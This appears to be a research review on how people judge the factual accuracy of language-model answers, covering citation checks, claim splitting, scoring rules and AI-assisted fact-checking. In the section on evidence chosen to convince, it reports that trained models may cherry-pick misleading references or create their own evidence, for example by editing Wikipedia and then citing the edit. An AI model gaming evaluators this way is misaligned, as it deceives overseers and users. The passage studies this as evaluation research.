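| Material | Raw agreement | Alpha | Seconds per item |
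|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 89% | 0.76 | 73 |
| Replies in chats about Wikipedia topics | 88% | 0.79 | 73 |
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 264 |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | 194 |

These figures are good for such a fussy task, and they are the best evidence among these projects that people can judge support consistently. The times are also encouraging, since two conversation items take less than two and a half minutes, which is faster than one of Lyu and colleagues' quick comparisons. But that speed came with practice. In the pilot, when annotators also had to write out their reasons, one such item took more than six minutes. The answers were also short, and each came with one known source.

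Agreement with experts was lower. Two of the researchers, acting as the experts, carefully judged 50 conversation answers and 50 news summaries. On the support question, the alpha between annotators and experts was 0.54 for the conversation answers and 0.61 for the summaries. Most of the disagreements involved vague wording, and annotators tended to be more lenient. For example, an answer about the singer John Mayer cited a passage that introduced its subject only as "mayer". The annotators accepted it, but the experts thought the passage didn't make clear who it was about. This case was harmless, but the same leniency could lead annotators to approve answers that their sources don't support.

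The test also penalises true statements that the source omits, such as the centenary in Answer A, so a developer who optimised for this test alone would get a model that copies its sources. Rashkin and colleagues found that news summaries a system built by copying sentences passed 99% of the time, while highlights written by journalists for the same kind of article passed only 54%.

### Supported but false

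Rashkin and colleagues deliberately don't assess whether the source is right, and suggest measuring source quality separately. Menick and colleagues showed how much this omission can matter when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Annotators who saw the evidence judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. The researchers then had the same answers judged without the evidence, against a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers. Only 22.2% were truthful and informative, almost the same as the underlying model's 21.2% without citations.

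When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues think that requiring a quote encourages such answers, because few pages state that energy drinks don't make people grow wings. The annotators' comments suggest that they could see such claims weren't literally true but ticked the box anyway, so better instructions might fix part of the problem.

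WebGPT, built by Nakano and colleagues, did better on the same questions. Its answers were truthful and informative 54% of the time, and it beat the GPT-3 models it was built on at every size they tested. Nakano and colleagues credit its preference for reliable sources, which they attribute to the search engine's filtering and to their instructions. GopherCite's annotators, by contrast, had instructions to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, and they did not rate the source separately. The two systems differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result is a reason to keep the trustworthiness rating.

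Rating sources also has limits. Dunn, then a research fellow at the University of Chicago, found many ambiguous cases when trying out WebGPT's procedure. In response to a request from Hilton, Dunn repeatedly tried to get false claims past increasingly strict procedures, as described in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*. The new versions aimed above all to avoid false approvals, and they dropped "common knowledge" as a form of support because people disagree about what it includes.

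The first version of the procedure required one reputable source, and a false claim passed. False claims also passed when Dunn tightened the definition of "reputable", and again when the procedure required several reputable sources. The last version also required a source that the evaluator found independently, but the claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of future events) still passed. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a CBC news article, a reference dictionary and two books by academics. An independent search didn't help much, because people who believe in precognition use the word more than sceptics do, and their material filled the top results.

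Dunn both wrote and judged the claims, and counted a source as supportive if someone could reasonably read it that way. A strict annotator applying the "according to" test might have objected to the word "conclusively". So the trials show that a false claim can meet every requirement, but not how often paid annotators would approve one. Dunn still recommends several reliable sources plus one that the evaluator finds, at least for the language models of the time.

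### Evidence chosen to convince

Precognition is an unusual topic, but training can make the problem more common. WebGPT's best version used best-of-n with 64 attempts at each question, and each attempt could visit different pages. Suppose the model finds the 20-year permit in 60 attempts at the Eiffel Tower question, and in the other four finds a careless travel page that gives 50 years. If one of those four has the most complete answer and the neatest quotation, the system may well choose it. Neither the annotator nor the reward model has the evidence from the other 60 attempts.

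Nakano and colleagues say that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that annotators will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions, and saw an early sign of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. In a test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the false belief seemed to get inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones, though the sample was too small to be sure. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources, and one answer stated that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought.

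A model might even create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite the edit, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow links.

As a remedy, they propose debate, a method in which models look for evidence for and against a claim and a person judges the result. Menick and colleagues make a similar suggestion, giving the example of a study that looks convincing until someone mentions that several others failed to replicate it. A comparison screen already offers a limited version of this, because the two answers may cite different pages. If Answer A cites the travel page and Answer B cites Nittle, the annotator can see both figures. But in WebGPT's steps, annotators check each answer against its own references, without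 checking whether those references contradict the other answer. Adding that check would take little extra work, although it wouldn't help when both answers cite the same bad page.

### When people reward the citation itself

In all of these procedures, annotators are asked to read the evidence. If they aren't asked, citations may simply make an answer look better. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a public arena for models that search the web. Between March and May 2025, it collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers with citations.

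The researchers added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and checked whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. A one-unit advantage in either would turn an even match into a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

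Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some way that the analysis missed, and a null result from 800 conversations is weak evidence that users overlook contradictions. Still, the near-identical figures for supporting and irrelevant citations are hard to explain if voters were checking them. This is a reason not to add references to a quick-comparison screen without changing anything else, because the reward model could then learn to favor any citation, relevant or not. This objection doesn't apply to WebGPT's procedure, which explicitly asks annotators about support.

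The votes are also a poor guide to which sources to trust. After controlling for the number of citations, users slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers read some of the rejected answers and found that the reasons had little to do with reliability. The Wikipedia articles were often long and only loosely relevant, or too out of date for a question about recent events.

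## The case for judging one claim at a time

Even with good sources, an annotator comparing two long answers has to keep a lot in mind at once. Supporters of claim-by-claim judging propose splitting both answers into claims, judging each claim, and using the results to compare the answers. Shi and colleagues take the idea from J. Scott Armstrong's research in the 1970s, which found that people often judge more accurately when they break a hard question into parts, especially when they are unsure of the answer.

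Developers also can't tell from a single verdict on a long answer which part the annotator was reacting to, or what was wrong with it, as Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Even a verdict on each sentence can be too coarse. In the biographies by an early version of ChatGPT that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) examined in *FActScore*, the average sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

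Min and colleagues also found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start, for all three systems they tested. But the annotators de Langis and colleagues studied skipped more words towards the end of an answer. An annotator who has to judge every claim must read to the last sentence, which is where the Eiffel Tower answers disagree.

### A screen that rearranges the answers

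Shi and colleagues' interface, DxHF, is the lightest version of the idea. Annotators never label a claim, and they still make one overall choice. The program only changes how they read the answers:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims, keeping to the original words as far as possible.
2. Another model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation. The lower the score, the paler the text.
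3. The program finds claims in the two answers with similar meanings and draws a line between them, labelled with a keyword.
4. When the annotator hovers over a claim or keyword, the program highlights the linked claims. The annotator can also sort the claims by relevance or group the links.
5. The annotator chooses the better answer. A "decompose" button opens this view, and the annotator can fold it away to read the two answers as ordinary text.

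For the Eiffel Tower pair, the program might well link "50 years" to "20 years", which would show the annotator the conflict. But the relevance score reflects how much a claim helps to answer the question, and the user didn't ask how long the tower was meant to stand, so both claims would probably appear in pale grey.

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators, using 50 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Both answers in each pair had at least five sentences, and their lengths differed by no more than 30 words. GPT-4 scored the helpfulness of each whole answer, or of each claim, from 0 to 1. The simulated annotator then chose between the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between the two scores multiplied by a reliability setting, β. At β = 0 the annotator guesses at random, and at β = 10 it nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer.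 Splitting answers into claims, combined with relevance scores and links, matched the original votes best across the range of β. When β was below 2, every version that used splitting beat the whole-answer version.

Some of this advantage may come from the arithmetic. Shi and colleagues describe an answer's score as the average of its claim scores, but their formula adds them up. If β is 1 and GPT-4 gives two whole answers scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the simulated annotator picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer instead has ten claims with those same average scores, the totals are 8 and 6, and the annotator picks the better one 88% of the time. The larger gap makes the annotator's choice less random without any improvement in how claims are judged.

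The study with real people is therefore more informative. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online, and each made five comparisons on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF. Their choices matched the reference labels 61.6% of the time on the ordinary screen and 66.3% of the time with DxHF, or about one extra match in every 21 comparisons. When the researchers excluded people who gave the highest certainty rating, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison.

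These figures are weak evidence about factual accuracy, because the reference labels were earlier helpfulness votes and Shi and colleagues also asked their participants about helpfulness. They also removed questions that needed expert knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, and plausible errors are most likely to fool people on those questions. That left only ten pairs, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result. Anthropic's labels are also noisy, so a better interface might not have been able to raise the score much.

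Shi and colleagues then tested which features mattered by having 36 more people make three comparisons with each of three versions. Participants matched the reference labels 66.7% of the time with the full version, 65.7% without links and 63% without relevance shading. With 108 comparisons per version, the full version led by one comparison and four comparisons respectively, which is too few to show whether either feature improves accuracy. Participants did rate the full version as more useful (4.31 out of 5, against 3.94 without links and 3.81 without shading).

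### Labelling every claim

Min and colleagues went much further by having people give every claim an absolute rating. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. They hired freelancers who had fact-checking experience and had each passed a two-hour test. The freelancers checked each claim against English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant".

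The "irrelevant" label is for claims that depend on a false one. One biography stated that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular television show. Annotators found no support for this, so they marked the further claim that it *was* a television show as irrelevant. Otherwise the system would have earned credit for a true statement it made only because of its mistake.

The work cost about $4 per biography. With 26 to 41 claims in each, that is 10 to 15 cents per claim, compared with the $2.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid for each judgement. Biographies are a favourable case because they consist mostly of specific, objective claims, and a single Wikipedia page often covers nearly all of them. Min and colleagues also saved time by giving each freelancer three biographies of the same person. Comparisons should save time in the same way, since both answers are about the same question.

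Two freelancers labelled a tenth of the biographies. They agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. For InstructGPT, supported and unsupported claims were about equally common, so chance can't explain much of the 96%. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were open to interpretation, such as whether having produced one music video meant that the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer". Most of the rest were mistakes.

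All this measures whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is a good approximation of accuracy for famous people but a weaker one for obscure people. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia didn't support. When they searched the whole web, they found support for three of them.

### Marking errors as training data

Claim labels can be used without converting them into comparisons. Wu and colleagues trained reward models directly on labels for parts of an answer, and they are the only researchers covered here who compared the result with training on ordinary preferences from the same annotators.

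The questions were factual but ambiguous, and each came with Wikipedia passages. Fifteen annotators, selected from about 70 applicants, highlighted text in the answers that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They also noted important information that each answer left out, then wrote a corrected version. In a separate task, the same people compared answers in pairs, considering all the errors they could find but not marking them.

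The detailed feedback and preference tasks each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65 on average, and Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive than preferences. This is true per question, but the annotator marks and corrects only one answer in the detailed task, while the preference task covers four answers and yields six comparisons, or about one a minute. The six comparisons overlap a lot, as Ouyang and colleagues found with their rankings, so they are less informative than six separate ones. Still, a developer who needs comparisons would have to pay for two marked answers to get one comparison.

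Annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but agreement on whether a sentence contained a factual error was 92%. Wu and colleagues therefore used whole sentences for factual errors in training, which gives up some of the precision that makes judging single claims attractive. Agreement was 83% for irrelevance and similar faults in parts of sentences, and 85% for whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues report that agreement on comparisons was lower, but give no figure.

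Each kind of fault had its own reward model. The factuality model scores each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, so the language model learns which sentence caused the problem. The total reward is a weighted sum of the three models' scores, with weights of 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 each for relevance and completeness.

Before this training, the factual reward model classified 74.9% of the language model's sentences as free of errors. The figure rose to 78.1% after training on preferences and to 81.6% after training on detailed feedback. This test favours the detailed method, because the same reward model guided its training. However, annotators who marked errors in answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors with the detailed method. They rated its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They rated its overall quality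 better in 30.5% of comparisons (61) and worse in 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues also report that their completeness reward model predicted the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the preference reward model. They take this as a sign that overall judgements are more ambiguous, and it probably is. But the test was not quite equal, because software built the completeness pairs from the annotators' corrections, whereas the preference pairs were people's actual choices. The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, which is less impressive than it sounds because about 68% of the sentences it trained on had no error.

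### Labelling only some of the claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so checking only a sample of them is an obvious way to save work. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tried this on summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three annotators gave each of 120 summaries an overall rating for faithfulness to the source and a yes/no judgement on each short unit, usually a clause. The share of "yes" judgements became the summary's score.

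Judging clauses brought the annotators' scores closer together. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between annotators fell from 14.0 to 7.8, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. Averaging accounts for some of this, because one careless mistake on a clause barely changes a score based on dozens of clauses. Even so, the closer agreement means that researchers need fewer summaries to tell two systems apart. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

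Krishna and colleagues then recalculated the scores using a random half of the clauses. The ranking of summaries stayed close to the full one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and 1 means they are identical. The spread between annotators grew by 30–40%. For the biomedical summaries, labelling 30% of the clauses or fewer gave a larger spread than a single overall rating did, so sampling too few clauses loses the benefit of splitting.

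Sampling works well here partly because the summaries had many errors, and Krishna and colleagues warn that it may miss problems in summaries with very few. Answer A in the Eiffel Tower pair has one false claim in five. An annotator who checks two of the five at random will miss it 60% of the time, and one who checks three will miss it 40% of the time. Sampling might be acceptable for estimating a model's average accuracy over a thousand answers, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two answers is better. For a single comparison, it makes more sense to check every claim that the two answers don't share.

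Another way to save time is to point annotators to the relevant part of the source. This hardly helped in a test by Krishna and colleagues, who had expected it to. They gave annotators 50 correct clauses and 50 with planted errors. Accuracy was 93% without highlighting in the source and 92% with it, even when the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences by hand. Highlighting helped annotators judge the first few clauses of each summary faster, but after that they knew the document well enough not to need it. Most said in a questionnaire that they had to read the whole source anyway.

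Their result may not carry over to annotators who check only one or two claims per document. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw passages retrieved by a search tool checked AI answers faster than people who had the full document, with similar quality. A fact-focused comparison usually involves a handful of claims and several web pages, so it is probably closer to this second case.

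### Colouring the doubtful phrases

An interface can leave the answer intact and colour each part according to how well the source supports it, instead of listing the claims separately. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested several such designs on 208 IBM employees in two experiments. Participants saw a question, an answer with deliberate errors and a source they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first and then six marked-up versions of it. The most popular version coloured the background of every phrase on a scale from red (probably wrong) to green (probably right).

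Ratings for how easy the answer was to check, on a seven-point scale, rose from 4.29 with plain text to 4.74 with coloured phrases in the first experiment. In the second, which used different questions, they rose from 4.81 to 5.03, but the difference was not statistically significant. Trust in the AI system rose clearly in both experiments, from 2.63 to 3.31 in the first and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second.

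It is odd that trust rose after the colours showed people how much of the answer was wrong (about half, in the first experiment). Do and colleagues suggest that flagging the errors reassured participants who had already noticed them and made those who had missed them more sceptical. Ratings did move in those directions, but only 17 of the 104 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the plain answer accurate. People who start with extreme ratings also tend to give more moderate ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

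The larger problem for annotation is that Do and colleagues asked people how easy checking felt but never measured whether they checked correctly. The colours were reliable by design, because the researchers had set the scores by hand or calculated them from a correct version of the answer. A real system will sometimes colour a false phrase green. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites another study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance (following a wrong AI suggestion and so doing worse than one would have unaided), but also made people reject more correct answers. An annotator who learns to distrust anything coloured red could penalise true claims.

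### Turning claim labels into a comparison

Once annotators have labelled the claims, the developer needs a rule for deciding which answer wins. WebGPT's annotators marked claims too, but then weighed everything up in their heads. A fixed rule is more consistent, and it makes the developer say openly how bad an error is. For the Eiffel Tower pair, the choice of rule decides the result:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
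|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 4/5 = 80% | 3/3 = 100% | B |
| Number of true claims | 4 | 3 | A |
| No false claims allowed | fails | passes | B |
| True claims minus k for each false one | 4 − k | 3 | B if k is more than 1 |

Min and colleagues score answers by the share of claims that are supported. This rule is easy to understand and doesn't reward length for its own sake, but it doesn't penalize omissions. If Answer B consisted only of the construction dates, it would still score 100%. The rule also allows trivial facts to offset an error. If Answer A added five more true facts about the tower, its score would rise from 80% to 90%, even though it would still contain the error about the 50 years.

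If answers are scored by their number of true claims, a model can gain by adding more claims, even if many of them are false. Allowing no false claims is the strictest rule, and it may be right for a medical dose. On long answers it stops being informative, because it treats an answer with one error in forty claims the same as one that is mostly invented.

The penalty rule lies between these extremes. The number k is how many true claims the developer would give up to avoid one false one. At k = 1 the Eiffel answers tie, and at k = 3 B wins 3 to 1. In general, if one answer has *t* more true claims and *f* more false claims than the other, the shorter one wins when k is greater than *t*/*f*. No experiment can determine what k should be, because it depends on how much harm an error would do. A developer might reasonably set it near 1 for trivia and far higher for legal advice.

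The rule also has to cover claims that nobody could check. Suppose the annotator confirms everything in Answer A except the centenary and the 50 years. If an unconfirmed claim scores zero, A scores 3 − k and B wins at any positive k. If it counts as false, as in Min and colleagues' division of claims into supported and unsupported, A scores 3 − 2k. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't settle 29% of their claims, so this choice could decide many comparisons.

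**Unequal importance.** *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of Min and colleagues' method, lists three assumptions behind the score: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. The third assumption is false for most answers. Krishna and colleagues also made it. They acknowledge that some units matter more than others, but point out that importance is hard to define across subjects and depends on the reader.

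Weights are easy to add to the penalty rule. Suppose the claims that answer the question (the dates and the fair) have a weight of 1 and the side details have a smaller weight, w. Then A scores 2 + 2w − kw and B scores 2 + w, so B leads by w(k − 1). Because the answers differ only in their side details, B still wins whenever k is more than 1, but by a smaller margin. With k = 3, B leads by 2 points if side details count fully and by only 0.2 if w is 0.1. A developer could record such a small lead as a weak preference or a tie, which seems about right for a mistake in something the user never asked about.

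Labels on an answer's claims don't show what the answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains that she lost her place in the line of succession, but never mentions how she regained it and became queen. The biography has high factual precision even though it omits the most important part of the story.

Wu and colleagues handled this with a separate label for missing information, which annotators applied to 75% of answers. When the researchers trained the language model without the completeness reward model, its answers became concise and factual but omitted relevant information. Without the relevance reward model, answers instead grew from about 102 words to 179 and copied large parts of the passages. The label was practical because annotators could compare each answer with the passages and a human-written reference answer. Without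 such material, annotators have to know what a complete answer would contain. Comparing two answers makes this a little easier, because each can include information the other left out.

### What can go wrong in the splitting

All these rules depend on how each answer is divided into claims. "Construction ran from 1887 to 1889" could be one claim, or two if the start and end dates are counted separately. Counting it as two in both answers doesn't change the gap under the penalty rule, but it raises A's share of true claims from 80% to 83%. The program can change which answer wins if it splits a sentence in one answer but not the matching sentence in the other.

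Language models don't split text into claims reliably enough for a developer to ignore how they do it. Min and colleagues' annotators split the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Current models are probably better than that early one, but the instructions can also cause errors. An example in DxHF's prompt splits a sentence about drivers into a list that includes both "driver must have his or her own ideas about what to do" and "driver must have ideas about what to do". An answer would be penalized twice for a false statement repeated in this way.

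Splitting can also remove the connections between claims. The same example sentence begins with "That's why", which is missing from every claim in the list. This matters for questions that ask for a reason. An answer could correctly state that the tower opened in 1889 and that Paris held a World's Fair that year, but wrongly deny that the two were connected. Annotators will catch this error only if the splitter includes the connection as a separate claim.

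Ought, a research organisation, ran an experiment that shows how much judges can miss when they see only fragments. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each one, supported by smaller claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations against the claim. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

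In one case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations sounded convincing because they called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". But the full review made it fairly clear that the characters were adults, and one was a college graduate. No short quotation could show this, because the evidence was spread across the review. With one method of combining the estimates, Ought counted nine false approvals among 49 claims. In eight of them, the judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing.

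How the judges' estimates were combined also made a big difference. Of the claims that passed, 90% were true under one setting but only 60% under two others. Ought's task was harder than most fact-checking because it involved interpreting a critic's opinions, and annotators who can open the whole source are in a better position than Ought's judges were. Even so, the results are a good reason to let the person judging a claim see the surrounding text in both the answer and the source.

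One participant in Shi and colleagues' study similarly warned that people who use the list of claims may never read the answer as a whole. The fold-away view reduces this risk only if annotators use it. A stricter design could show both answers in full before opening the list, though this would add some reading time.

The list of claims can also hide how confidently an answer is worded. A splitter designed to extract facts will probably drop Answer B's hedges. This helps B in a comparison of factual quality, because its tentative wording no longer makes it look weaker than A. But the hedges also help the user see which details to double-check. If the developer wants the model to keep them when it really is unsure, the annotator has to judge them separately, with the original wording on the screen.

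## The case for AI help and for sending people only the uncertain cases

Interfaces such as DxHF already use AI to split answers into claims and link the ones that conflict. AI could also do some of the judging, and researchers disagree about how much. Take the claim that the plan was for the Eiffel Tower to stand for 50 years. In order of increasing influence on the result, an AI system could:

- find Nittle's article and quote the sentence about the 20-year permit
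- criticise Answer A by pointing out that the figure of 50 years looks wrong
- propose a verdict, such as "inaccurate", with or without its reasons
- decide alone, so that no annotator ever sees the claim.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, argue that typical people can no longer reliably evaluate language models' answers without help, and that the models will keep improving while people won't. The main worry about AI help is that annotators will rely too much on wrong suggestions. If the same AI system advises every annotator, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, and collecting more votes won't average those out.

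One proposal for limiting both problems is to let AI decide the cases where it is confident and have people decide the rest, perhaps with some help.

### Routing by confidence

Google DeepMind tested this division of labour in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, would be "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict became the gold label.

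The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33 runs per sentence. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.

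The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, which was better than human annotators did alone or by majority vote. The researchers recruited 475 people with no special skill in fact-checking through the website Prolific and let them search the web. Single annotators were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six people judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix.

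But it did not do better everywhere. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the annotators' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% overall. The gain follows from simple arithmetic:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share sent to people} \times (\text{people's accuracy} - \text{AI's accuracy on those cases})$$

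Here the share is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and the difference is 10.8 percentage points, so the gain is about 1.6 points.

By the same arithmetic, routing would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5% even with perfect annotators, because more than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences it was confident about. It was right about 92% of the time on those sentences, which left roughly 125 wrong verdicts that no annotator would see. For example, if 20 of 33 runs call the 50-year claim inaccurate, the confidence is 0.61 and the claim goes to a person. But if 31 of the 33 runs wrongly call it accurate because of an error on a travel page, the confidence is 0.94 and no person checks the verdict.

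Sending annotators only the uncertain sentences saves a great deal of time. Annotators made about 25 judgements an hour on the full set, and about 15 an hour in a later round with harder cases and evidence to read. At those speeds, five judgements on every sentence would take around 380 hours, while five on each of the 280 uncertain sentences would take around 95.

The 89.3% may not hold for other data or other checkers. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set on which to choose it. Routing also needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy. Their checker's score did so fairly well, but another checker's might not. It would be sensible to choose the threshold on one set of gold labels, test it on another, and keep sending people a random sample of the confident cases.

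The annotators also rated single sentences rather than comparing two answers. Suppose each answer in a pair has ten sentences and uncertain sentences are as common as they were in this study. About three of the twenty sentences would need a human label. If uncertain sentences were spread at random, only about 4% of pairs would have none, so sending people every pair with an uncertain sentence would save almost no human work. It would be better to send only the uncertain sentences, then combine all the labels with a scoring rule such as the penalty of k true claims for each false one. The AI would still mislabel one or two of the other seventeen sentences on average, and one mistake can change the winner of a close comparison.

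### What to show people on the uncertain cases

Annotators most need help with the uncertain cases, where the AI's verdict is least reliable. Jain and colleagues therefore tested ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group had no help. The others saw some part of the AI checker's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The debate group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

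The table gives the accuracy of single annotators on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from having no help was not statistically significant.

| What annotators saw | Overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% or 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
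| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84%, better | worse |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two versions) | no clear change | better | no clear change |
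| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the appendix. The lower one fits the breakdown in the last two columns. Quoted evidence therefore raised accuracy by four or six percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

This display was the only one that improved overall accuracy. Annotators who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, the overall figure implies that they were right on only about 45% of sentences, compared with about 61% without help. These effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was wrong on about two in five of the uncertain cases. If the AI were wrong on only one case in eight, the same display could look very helpful. A developer who tests displays on all the data but uses them only for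 uncertain cases may therefore choose the wrong display.

Quoted evidence probably works because it leaves the conclusion to the annotator. An AI checker can find the sentence about the 20-year permit and still be wrong about whether it contradicts a 50-year plan. If the interface shows the sentence without the checker's verdict, the annotator can use what the checker found without being influenced by its reasoning. Search results alone didn't help, perhaps because the annotators still had to find the useful passage themselves.

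Annotators took longer with every form of help, and evidence was one of the slower forms. The benefit therefore has to come from better accuracy or from sending people fewer cases.

Jain and colleagues also offered to double annotators' pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. With the bonus, unaided annotators' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. The bonus also didn't make people who saw the AI's reasoning less likely to follow its wrong verdicts.

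### When annotators improve

To get their main result of 91.3%, the researchers showed quoted evidence to a larger group and collected about six judgements per sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain cases, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. But some people in the larger group had taken part in earlier rounds, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

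In the study's last round, single annotators working without AI help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Sending people only the uncertain cases still improved accuracy, which reached 90.3% when a majority vote of unaided annotators decided those cases. Showing annotators quoted evidence raised this only to 90.5%, with no significant benefit on the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well reduced single annotators' accuracy on those cases from 74.1% to 70.0%.

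This pattern makes sense because better annotators gain less from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice. It also means a developer can't test a display once on newcomers and keep it for years. A small group of annotators should keep working without help so the developer can tell when the help stops being useful.

### Why people follow wrong verdicts

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found much the same problem on a different task. In the study, 80 people each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half of them were false. One group saw only the claims, and each of the other four groups had a different kind of help. ChatGPT based its explanations on Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

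| What annotators saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, which is no real difference, but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people who had only the claim and were mostly guessing, as the last column shows. A developer who measured only overall accuracy and time would miss this and see the explanations as an obvious improvement.

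In their comments, people often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they weren't noticing the wrong ones. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it.

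People who saw both the passages and an explanation took slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, and were no more accurate overall. When ChatGPT was wrong, those with both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the passages, although with 16 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

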